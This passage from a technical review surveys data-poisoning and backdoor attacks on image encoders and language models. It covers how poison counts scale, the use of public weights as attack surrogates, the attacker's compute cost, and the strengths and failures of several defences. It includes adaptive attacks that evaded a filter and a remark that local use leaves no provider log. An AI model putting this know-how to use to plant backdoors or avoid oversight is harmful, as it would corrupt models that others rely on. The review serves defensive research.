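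Graf and colleagues kept the poison's share of the data fixed across model sizes, so their larger models trained on more poison. Their results allow a rough check of the constant-count idea. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a share of 0.01%, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 at a share of 0.001%, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. A similar amount of poison had a similar effect even though the larger model had about eleven times as much data.

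Another pair of models fits this pattern less well. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the largest model shifted by 11.2 after about 520,000. This may reflect some dilution, but far less than the ninefold difference in data would predict if only the poisoned share mattered.

### What carries over to images?

In the closest image experiment, which predates the language-model work by four years, Carlini and Terzis varied the amount of data used to train CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was equally strong whether the dataset contained 50,000 image-caption pairs or 3 million, even though the poison's share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pictures, the backdoor stayed strong up to a million pairs and weakened at two and three million.

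This looks like a threshold that rises slowly with dataset size. However, the evidence is based on how similar the trigger made the features of different images, not on how often the model gave the attacker's answer. Training enough models to measure success rates would have taken too much computation.

Their attack on a single photo fits less well with the idea that the same number of poisoned examples works at any dataset size. Fifteen copies of the photo in YFCC worked only half as often as three in CC3M, which is a fifth of YFCC's size. But the datasets differ in more than size. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons CLIP through its training captions, also needed more poison on YFCC and attributes this to YFCC's noisier captions.

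In a small dataset, a low poisoning rate may produce too few poisoned images for an attack to work. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) suggests this is why a low rate failed against some vision models on EuroSAT, a small set of satellite images.

Carlini and Terzis also varied model size. The backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters. At 5 million, the size of DeiT-Ti, its effect ranged from almost none to strong, and at 30 million it was strong every time. The smaller models were also less accurate, so they may have lacked the capacity to learn the trigger alongside everything else.

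For vision transformers, the evidence on size is thinner:

- **CLIP.** *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) planted backdoors in both a Base and a Large vision transformer, using 1,500 poisoned pairs out of 500,000. With only one poison count, the experiment can't show which model needed less.
- **Supervised transformers.** BadViT succeeded every time on three sizes of DeiT when 10% of the images were poisoned, so there was no room for a difference to appear. The marks that Bouaziz and colleagues hid in ImageNet worked better as DeiT grew, but their ResNets showed no such trend. They computed each mark on a surrogate of the victim's own size.
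- **DINO.** No published test seems to vary the size of a DINO encoder, or of its training set, while holding the poison fixed.

Model size may also affect how easily backdoors can be detected and removed. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that backdoors were harder to remove from CLIP than from a ResNet-18, but easier to detect. The two models also differ in their data and training method, so size may not explain these results.

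### Why a trigger resists dilution

A simple model shows how clean data could fail to dilute a backdoor. Suppose one weight w responds only to the trigger. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so they contribute nothing to the gradient for w. If the victim goes through the data once, with learning rate η and batch size B, then n poisoned images move the weight by about

Δw ≈ ηns / B,

where s is the size of each poisoned image's gradient for w. The number of clean images does not appear. The formula also fits the finding that a higher learning rate reduces the number of poisoned examples needed.

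In practice, the size of the dataset can still matter. Weight decay shrinks w at every step, so the effect of a rare trigger fades between appearances. A developer with more data may also use larger batches, which reduce the effect of each poisoned image. Most triggers also activate the same weights as some clean images.

Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* They solve a small classifier exactly to find how strong a trigger must be when poison makes up a share π of one class. With fixed features, success depends on πα², where α is the trigger's strength. If the model can learn a new feature for the trigger, success depends on πα⁴. When the poison share falls 100-fold, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong if features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the model can learn a new one. A frozen encoder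 should therefore be harder to backdoor with rare poison than one the victim trains fully.

This does not fully explain the near-constant count, although they present it as the mechanism. If the trigger's strength stays the same, πα⁴ stays the same only when π does, so the attacker still needs to poison a fixed share of the data. The disagreement probably arises because their classifier minimises an average loss over the whole dataset, which makes the share matter, whereas a language model may see each document only once. Their image tests were also small, using pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the main comparison, they replaced the images with random data that had the same averages and correlations.

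### Why the dog photo may be different

In clean-label targeted poisoning, the victim's clean data directly counteracts the attack. The unaltered dog photo looks like other dog photos, which train the model to output "dog". Adding more of them should make the attack harder, but this doesn't apply to attacks that use a trigger found in no clean image.

In gradient matching, the poison's effect depends on its share of the dataset. In the earlier example with 1% poison, the poisoned frog images contributed 0.24 to the inner product with the attacker's gradient and the clean images contributed −0.15. The total was 0.09, so the step helped the attacker. If the victim doubles the dataset by adding similar clean images, the frogs' contribution halves to 0.12 while the clean images' contribution stays about the same. The total falls to about −0.03, so the step works against the attacker.

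Geiping and colleagues altered similar numbers of images on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and had broadly similar success, although ImageNet is about 25 times as large. This might suggest that larger datasets don't dilute poison, but the poisoned share of the chosen class was about five times as high on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't show whether the count or the share matters. Testing that would require adding clean images of the same classes while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed.

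A pixel-optimised attack also depends on the surrogate, because a pattern computed on one model has to produce a useful gradient in another. A white square doesn't have this dependence, since it is the same for every victim. Larger victims could be easier targets if they learn faint patterns better, or harder ones if their training makes them less like the surrogate. The language-model experiments can't show which is true because they used poison that wasn't computed against a model.

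### From DeiT-Ti to large encoders

DeiT-Ti has about 5 million parameters. The Base vision transformer has 17 times as many, and the largest DINOv3 encoder, with 6.7 billion, has about 1,300 times as many. Most of Peery's experiments also used much smaller images than large encoders usually process.

Peery attacked only DeiT-Ti, so the thesis can't show a trend with model size. Its results may understate the danger to larger models, because small CLIP models learned backdoors unreliably and Bouaziz's marks worked worst on DeiT-Ti. They may instead overstate the danger, because DeiT-Ti had low clean accuracy in Peery's main test.

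Current encoders are also pretrained on hundreds or thousands of times as many images as DeiT-Ti, which was pretrained on ImageNet alone. A model with better features for dogs might be less affected by a few hundred altered frog images. But it might also need only slight fine-tuning, which would keep it close to the public weights the attacker used to compute the poison and could make the attack more effective.

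A useful test would fine-tune several sizes of one encoder family with the same data and recipe, lowering the poison budget at each size until the attack failed. It would need many target photos because some are far easier to attack than others. Success rates at a single high budget, such as BadViT's 10%, are weak evidence about scaling.

### Public weights as surrogates

Large encoders take a great deal of computation to train, but public weights spare attackers most of it. If the victim fine-tunes a published encoder, the attacker can download the same weights and start from exactly the same model without any pretraining.

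Gradient matching takes a million image evaluations to compute 500 poisoned images, however large the victim's dataset is. A forward pass through a 6.7-billion-parameter encoder takes about 2.6 × 10¹² operations for an image of 196 patches. If each evaluation takes as much computation as eight forward passes, the whole attack takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or six hours on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ a second. The model and three vectors of the same size would take up 107 GB at 4 bytes per number, before any intermediate results. Many single processors have less memory than that, but the attack still needs far fewer resources than pretraining such an encoder.

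An exact metagradient would still take several training runs per update, but these would be runs of fine-tuning and not of pretraining.

Downloading the weights also removes oversight. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) that someone who runs a generative model locally needs no account with a provider and leaves no usage log with one. The same is true of someone who runs an image encoder locally.

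Researchers can use public checkpoints from the middle of training to avoid repeating part of a pretraining run. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, from three such checkpoints, using the saved state of its optimiser. Each time, the model learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned batches. Defenders can use this method to measure a model's vulnerability, but attackers could also use it to test poison. The method requires intermediate checkpoints and optimiser states, and many developers release only the final weights.

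Public weights help the attacker less when the victim pretrains a new encoder, because the attacker has to place the poison before the new weights exist. The best available surrogate is then an earlier release or a similar model from another developer. Geiping and colleagues still used published ImageNet models as surrogates to successfully poison ResNet-18s trained from scratch. Nobody seems to have tested whether poison computed on one generation of a large vision transformer works on the next.

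## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A victim can't stop an attacker from downloading the same public encoder, so defences have to act on the data or the training. The earliest of these defences acts when the images arrive.

### Checking where the images came from

Some dataset maintainers now publish hashes, which act as fingerprints for the image files. Checking these hashes when downloading the images stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards every image that a website has merely resized. Maintainers can avoid this loss by storing a fixed snapshot of the images, so that everyone trains on the same copies.

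Hashes need much less storage than a snapshot of the images. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for LAION-400M's 408 million images take up 13 GB, while a snapshot would take up about 40 TB at 100 kB per image.

An attacker who knows about either measure can bypass it by posting the poisoned frog images before the maintainer records them. A supplier can also send a poisoned dataset with matching hashes, which show only that the files arrived unchanged. All of this applies to any architecture, including vision transformers.

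Geiping and colleagues argue that securing the whole data pipeline is the best protection, because neither human checks nor outlier detection reliably catches clean-label poison. They didn't test this, but one of their experiments suggests that an attack can work even when the victim misses many of the poisoned images. They trained victim models on a random 30% of a poisoned ImageNet, as if the attacker had posted 1,000 images and the victim had collected only 300, and the attack still worked in three of five runs. But the sampling removed clean images in the same proportion, so the poison's share of the data stayed the same.

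A snapshot also preserves the exact images the victim trained on, so if the model later makes a suspicious error, the victim can search them for the cause.

### Why do outlier filters miss the poison?

Many older filters rely on poisoned images having unusual feature vectors in a trained model. In a class of frog images, for example, the victim computes a feature vector for every image and removes those far from the class average. This is a sensible way to look for feature collision, which moves poisoned frog images towards another class, such as dogs, in feature space.

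Gradient matching doesn't need to move the features. It aligns gradients across all layers, and Geiping and colleagues found that the poisoned images' features were distributed much like those of clean images. They tested a filter on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 poisoned images, 40% of one class, and averaged the results over six attacks:

| Share of the class removed | Poisoned images removed by the filter | Poisoned images removed at random | Clean images lost to the filter |
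|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 200 | 252 |
| 20% | 467 | 400 | 533 |

Even the filter's stricter setting left 1,533 poisoned images, about 3% of the training set. In the paper's other tests on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training set was enough for the attack to succeed about 90% of the time. The attacker hadn't tried to evade the filter. The model was a convolutional network, but the explanation doesn't depend on convolution.

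### Tracing an error back to its cause

A victim who suspects a particular prediction can search for the training images behind it. Hammoudeh and Lowd designed GAS, the score that Peery borrowed to choose frogs, for this purpose. They reason that a small set of poisoned images must have an unusually strong influence on the target, whereas an ordinary prediction depends on many weak influences. Their procedure, FIT, works like this:

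1. Save the model at several points during training.
2. For each test image under suspicion, compute the gradient of the loss with the label the model predicted. Compare its direction with that of every training image's gradient, at each saved point.
3. Flag the test image if an unusual number of training images score very highly.
4. Remove those training images and train again.

This suits gradient matching well, because if the model labels the dog photo "frog", the gradient the defender computes in step 2 is the one the attacker tried to imitate.

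However, the attacker aligns the *sum* of the poisoned gradients with the target gradient, and the individual scores can be much lower. Suppose 500 poisoned frogs have gradients of equal length, each with a cosine of 0.1 to the target gradient, and the remaining parts point in unrelated directions. Those parts largely cancel, and the sum has a cosine of 0.91. Whether the defender notices the poisoned frogs then depends on how the clean frogs score.

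To show why GAS ignores the length of each gradient, Hammoudeh and Lowd hid 150 images related to handwritten digits among 10,000 others. Older methods failed to connect these images with the test digits they influenced. Ignoring gradient length improved the ranking's area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times.

The method leaves most of the training data alone and doesn't require a set of images that the victim knows to be clean. But it has to compute a separate gradient for every training image at each saved model. For each saved model, this adds roughly an epoch of computation on CIFAR-10, or another full pass over a pretraining set of 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP's loss also makes each gradient depend on the rest of the batch.

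The victim also has to know which predictions to check. The operator of a face-recognition door could examine every face the system admits, but someone who classifies millions of photos may never suspect the one dog photo that the attacker targeted.

Hammoudeh and Lowd report that GAS worked on images, speech and text, even against an attacker who optimised the poison to evade it. Their text models were transformers, but their image classifiers were convolutional networks. Peery used GAS on DeiT-Ti, a vision transformer, but only to strengthen the attack, and did not test it as a defence.

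### Giving images new captions

Image-text data allows another kind of check, because a false caption usually matches its image poorly. OTCCLIP (Zhang et al., 2025) replaces captions during CLIP training. In every second epoch, it compares each image with a pool of 10,000 recent captions and trains on the best match instead of the original caption. A dog photo captioned as a frog should then get a caption about a dog.

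Earlier methods compared one feature vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. OTCCLIP compares regions of the image with individual words. It sets the cost of pairing region u with word v at one minus their similarity, and looks for the cheapest way to pair them all:

cost = min Σ TᵤᵥCᵤᵥ over all plans T,

where Tᵤᵥ is the weight that the plan assigns to the pair. Every region has to give out a fixed total weight, and every word has to receive one. This is an optimal transport problem, and a small additional term makes it quick to solve approximately.

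Suppose a photo has two regions, a dog and some grass. The distance between a region and its matching word is 0.1, and the distance between the dog and the word "frog" is 0.9. With the caption "frog, grass", the dog is paired with "frog" and the grass with "grass". Each pair gets half the weight, so the total distance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With "dog, grass", the total is only 0.1, so OTCCLIP picks that caption.

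The table shows how often the attacks worked on models trained from scratch on about a million pairs from CC3M. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are two earlier defences.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photo, false captions | 93.8% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Patch trigger (BadNets) | 93.3% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended trigger | 99.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Image-warping trigger | 97.4% | 26.3% | 3.4% | 0% |

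OTCCLIP lowered the attack success rate in all 15 combinations of attack and dataset that Zhang and colleagues tried. The highest success rate with OTCCLIP was 6.3%, for the single-photo attack on COCO, a smaller captioned dataset. All the success rates for this attack are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on only 16 photos. The paper gives conflicting poison budgets for this attack, 0.05% and 0.5%.

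With the defence, a linear classifier on the encoder's features averaged 56.7% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 48.7% without a defence. One epoch of training took 2 hours 7 minutes, compared with 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP and 4 hours 11 minutes for SafeCLIP. The timing comparison doesn't include ordinary CLIP training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew of the defence and optimised the trigger to make the poisoned image fit its false caption. This attack never succeeded, but they don't report whether the new trigger worked on an undefended model, so it may have been a poor trigger. All their image encoders were ResNet-50s, so the experiments don't show how well the defence would work on a vision transformer, where patch tokens could take the place of the regions.

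### Looking for agreement between rankings

OTCCLIP keeps every image and changes the captions. TraceGuard (Li et al., 2026) instead removes suspicious image-caption pairs before training. It looks for traces that a group of poisoned pairs leaves in the dataset as a whole, even if each pair looks plausible on its own.

TraceGuard measures, in several ways, mismatches between how close captions are in feature space and how close their images are. If 500 unrelated pictures all have captions about frogs, for instance, the captions are close together but the pictures are far apart. TraceGuard also counts how often phrases recur and checks whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit the neighbouring images better. It builds five rankings from six measurements and gives each image-caption pair one point for every ranking that places it in the top 10%.

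TraceGuard then removes the share p of the dataset that maximises p(c − 2), where c is the average number of points inside the candidate set minus the average outside it. Suppose the top 5% of pairs average 4 points, the next 5% average 2, and the whole dataset averages 0.5. Removing 5% scores 0.084 and removing 10% scores 0.078, so the filter starts with 5%. It can then replace this set with one whose pairs share unusual phrases or one that stands out more sharply on a single measurement.

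On average across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones, while the next best filter removed 46.9% and 23.0%. For selected attacks, the table shows the difference in percentage points from undefended models trained in the same way.

| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in attack success | Change in clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
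| One photo, false captions | 100% | 4.8% | −100 | +1.1 |
| BadCLIP (optimised trigger) | 99.2% | 3.6% | −69.7 | +0.3 |
| BadCLIP++ | 100% | 4.7% | −88.2 | −2.4 |
| Shadowcast (misleading but plausible pairs) | 100% | 7.4% | −97.0 | −18.8 |
| TokenSwap | 92.1% | 7.9% | −43.3 | −9.7 |
| ToxicTextCLIP (poisoned captions) | 91.3% | 4.1% | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| CBV (clean-label trigger) | 90.0% | 5.8% | +2.4 | −0.2 |

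After TraceGuard removed pairs from the training data, BadCLIP++ succeeded 4% of the time. When Li and colleagues removed the same number of pairs at random, it still succeeded 89% of the time, so the improvement doesn't come from training on less data.

TraceGuard did not weaken the ToxicTextCLIP attack, which succeeded 93.1% of the time before filtering and 94.0% after it, although the filter had found more than 90% of the poisoned pairs. In a separate run, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard had detected, and the attack still worked 79% of the time. Removing all the poisoned pairs cut that to 1.6%, so the few that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack.

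CBV also succeeded slightly more often after filtering, but it had worked only 4.4% of the time on the undefended model. Its designers had reported success rates above 80%, so this test is poor evidence for or against the filter.

Rematching captions may help where filtering fails. In the same experiments, RoCLIP cut ToxicTextCLIP's success by 92.9 points but also lowered clean performance by 17.8 points. It had no effect on BadCLIP. Li and colleagues didn't include OTCCLIP in their comparison, so these results don't show which of the two newer defences is better.

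TraceGuard greatly lowered clean performance on Shadowcast, but removing only the poisoned pairs lowered it by about as much. The loss therefore isn't mainly due to the clean pairs that TraceGuard discarded. The poisoned pairs had apparently also helped the model with its normal task.

### When does TraceGuard break down?

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against three attacks adapted by an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. For BadCLIP++, changing both the images and the wording cut the share of poison detected from 100% to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate with no defence in place from 87% to 8%. For MP-Nav, an attack that links one concept to another, changing the images also made the attack almost useless.

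Using two different wordings helped the third attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, evade the filter. Detection fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 2% to 16%. The success rate was 34% without a defence, so the filter still roughly halved it.

Small poison budgets can also be a problem. In another test, TraceGuard discarded 10% of each dataset but found none of BadCLIP++'s poison at four budgets below 5%. This is hard to reconcile with the main test, in which it found all the poison at a budget of about 0.3% (inferred from the reported removal rates). The two tests used different samples of data, so the result may depend on details that a victim can't foresee.

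TraceGuard's detection rate also depends on the encoder it uses. It computes its measurements with a frozen CLIP vision transformer that has 32-pixel patches. Switching to CLIP's version with 16-pixel patches cut detection of BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1%, while detection stayed at 100% with a CLIP ResNet-50. The results aren't broken down by the architecture of the victim model's own image encoder.

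Filtering also discards examples when the data is clean. TraceGuard removed 5–10% of three unpoisoned datasets and 20% of a mixture of four sources. It removed 41% of the mixture's CC3M pairs but only 6% of its pairs from COCO's validation set, and this imbalance could distort what the model learns.

Filtering about 600,000 pairs took between three and four hours. Computing the features and first scores took 79–107 minutes of that, and this time grew roughly in proportion to dataset size. At the same rate, this step alone would take five to seven weeks for LAION-400M on the same hardware, although a developer could split it across more machines.

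None of the 19 attacks used gradient matching. A correctly labelled image of a frog with a faint pattern added still looks like a frog and has a caption about a frog, so there is little reason to expect a mismatch between the image and its caption.

### Adding noise to training

A victim who can't find the poisoned data can try to limit its effect. Mixup and CutMix do this with little downside, though they don't reliably stop gradient matching attacks. Differential privacy is a stricter approach, originally meant to stop a model from revealing individual training examples.

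Training is differentially private with parameter α if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] ≤ e^α · Pr[training on D gives a model in S].

(α is usually written ε, but ε already stands for the perturbation bound here.) Suppose that one clean training run in 1,000 produces a model that labels the dog photo "frog". With α = 1, a single poisoned image can raise this to at most 2.7 in 1,000. Each further image multiplies the limit by 2.7 again, so for ten images the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, which gives no protection. Keeping the factor below 150 for 500 poisoned frog images would require α = 0.01, and a smaller α means more noise.

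The standard method shortens each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise to the total. Geiping and colleagues limited only the gradient of the whole batch, which is faster but lets one image with a very large gradient dominate a step. They measured the attack's success and the model's accuracy as they increased the noise, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning budget of 1%.

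Adding noise reduced the attack's success rate to below 15% only when it also lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, from about 92% to about 72% or less. The model would therefore misclassify roughly 2,000 more of the 10,000 test images to defend against an attack that causes one error.

Geiping and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how much noise the victim used and applied the same treatment while computing the poison, with fresh noise at each update. They found that this countered the defence effectively. Their test doesn't show the trade-off for a pretrained vision transformer, which starts with good features and needs less training.

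### Voting among separately trained models

The defences described so far don't guarantee protection against several poisoned images. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides such a guarantee by splitting the training data into k separate parts and training one model on each. A hash of each image and its label determines which part it belongs to. At test time the models vote, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

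An inserted image enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result can't change as long as the attacker makes no more than

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

insertions or deletions. (If the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, the gap counts as one vote smaller.)

Suppose nine models vote on the dog photo, with seven for "dog" and two for "frog". One poisoned image can change the vote to 6–3, and two can change it to 5–4, but "dog" still wins. A third could make it 4–5. The formula gives 2.5, so the guarantee covers two inserted images.

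Altering an image can do more harm than inserting one, because the change can give the image a new hash and move it to a different part. That counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the 7–2 vote protects against only one altered image.

The guarantee holds however the attacker computes the poison, even if they know exactly how the defence works. It assumes that training is deterministic, so that models whose data hasn't changed vote as before. It also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't cause errors in models trained on clean data.

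On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the predictions for at least half of the test images against nine insertions, equivalent to four altered images. Peery's smallest successful attack altered 50 images. To guarantee a prediction against that many, the victim would need at least 200 models that all agree, each trained on 250 images. Against 500 altered images, the victim would need 2,000 models, each trained on 25 images.

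*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each part of the data to train several models in a structured way. There may be little room for further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), such voting schemes come within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. This result depends on an unproven conjecture.

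### Could a large transformer afford the vote?

Training many models needn't take more time than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that each model sees less data and can be smaller. Most of a network's computation grows with the square of its width, so they divide the width by √k. Their test used ResNet-50s on ImageNet, with the pictures reduced to 64×64 pixels:

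| Models | Width | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Most insertions the vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s | 0 |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 s | 2 |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 s | 4 |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 s | 8 |

Training got faster, but classification took almost six times as long with 16 models, partly because the final layer, with its 1,000 classes, shrinks only in proportion to the width. The figures in the last column apply when all the models agree, and eight insertions is very few for a dataset of 1.28 million images.

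Training many narrower models on separate shares of the data is poorly suited to large pretrained transformers. A downloaded encoder has a fixed width, so each narrower model would need its own pretraining. Splitting LAION-400M among 200 models would leave each with about 2 million image-text pairs. The CLIP models that Zhang and colleagues trained on 1 million pairs classified only about a tenth of ImageNet images correctly without further training.

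If the victim instead fine-tunes 200 full copies of a 6.7-billion-parameter encoder, the copies take up 5.4 TB at 4 bytes per parameter, and every test image must pass through all of them. The copies also start from the same pretrained encoder, so if that encoder is poisoned, it could corrupt every vote at once.

Voting takes much less computation if the victim trusts the encoder and freezes it. Two hundred linear classifiers on DeiT-Ti's features have 386,000 parameters in total, and each image needs to pass through the encoder only once. The guarantee would then cover the adaptation data but not the pretraining data. Good features should also let each classifier learn from fewer images, as voting requires.

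Hammoudeh and Lowd note that models with certified defences can make up to ten times as many errors on clean data. Limiting the influence of each training image also prevents a model from learning a rare case from one or two genuine examples.

The table covers the tests described in this section.

| Defence | Threat covered | Cost | Attacker who knows of it | Vision transformer | Strength of evidence |
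|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and snapshots | Images that change after the maintainer records them | Lost images or storage | Can post the poison earlier | Works with any model | Strong, but for a narrow threat |
| Outlier removal | Feature collision | Lost clean images | Not tested | Not tested | Good evidence that it fails against gradient matching |
| Gradient tracing | Targeted poisoning and backdoors, on predictions the victim checks | A gradient per training image for each saved model, then retraining | Tested, reported to work | Not tested | Moderate |
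| OTCCLIP | False captions and triggers in image-text data | Slower training | Tested, without an undefended comparison | Not tested | Moderate, on small datasets |
| TraceGuard | Groups of poisoned image-text pairs | About 5% of clean pairs, sometimes 20% | One of three adapted attacks partly got through | Used by the filter, results not separated for victims | Moderate, with clear failures |
| Noise from differential privacy | Any small set of poisoned images | Over 20 points of CIFAR-10 accuracy | Attacker can adapt to the noise | Not tested | Weak as a practical defence |
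| Partition voting | Any poison, up to a fixed number of images | Many models, less data for each | Covered by the proof | Not tested | Proof, but only for a few images |
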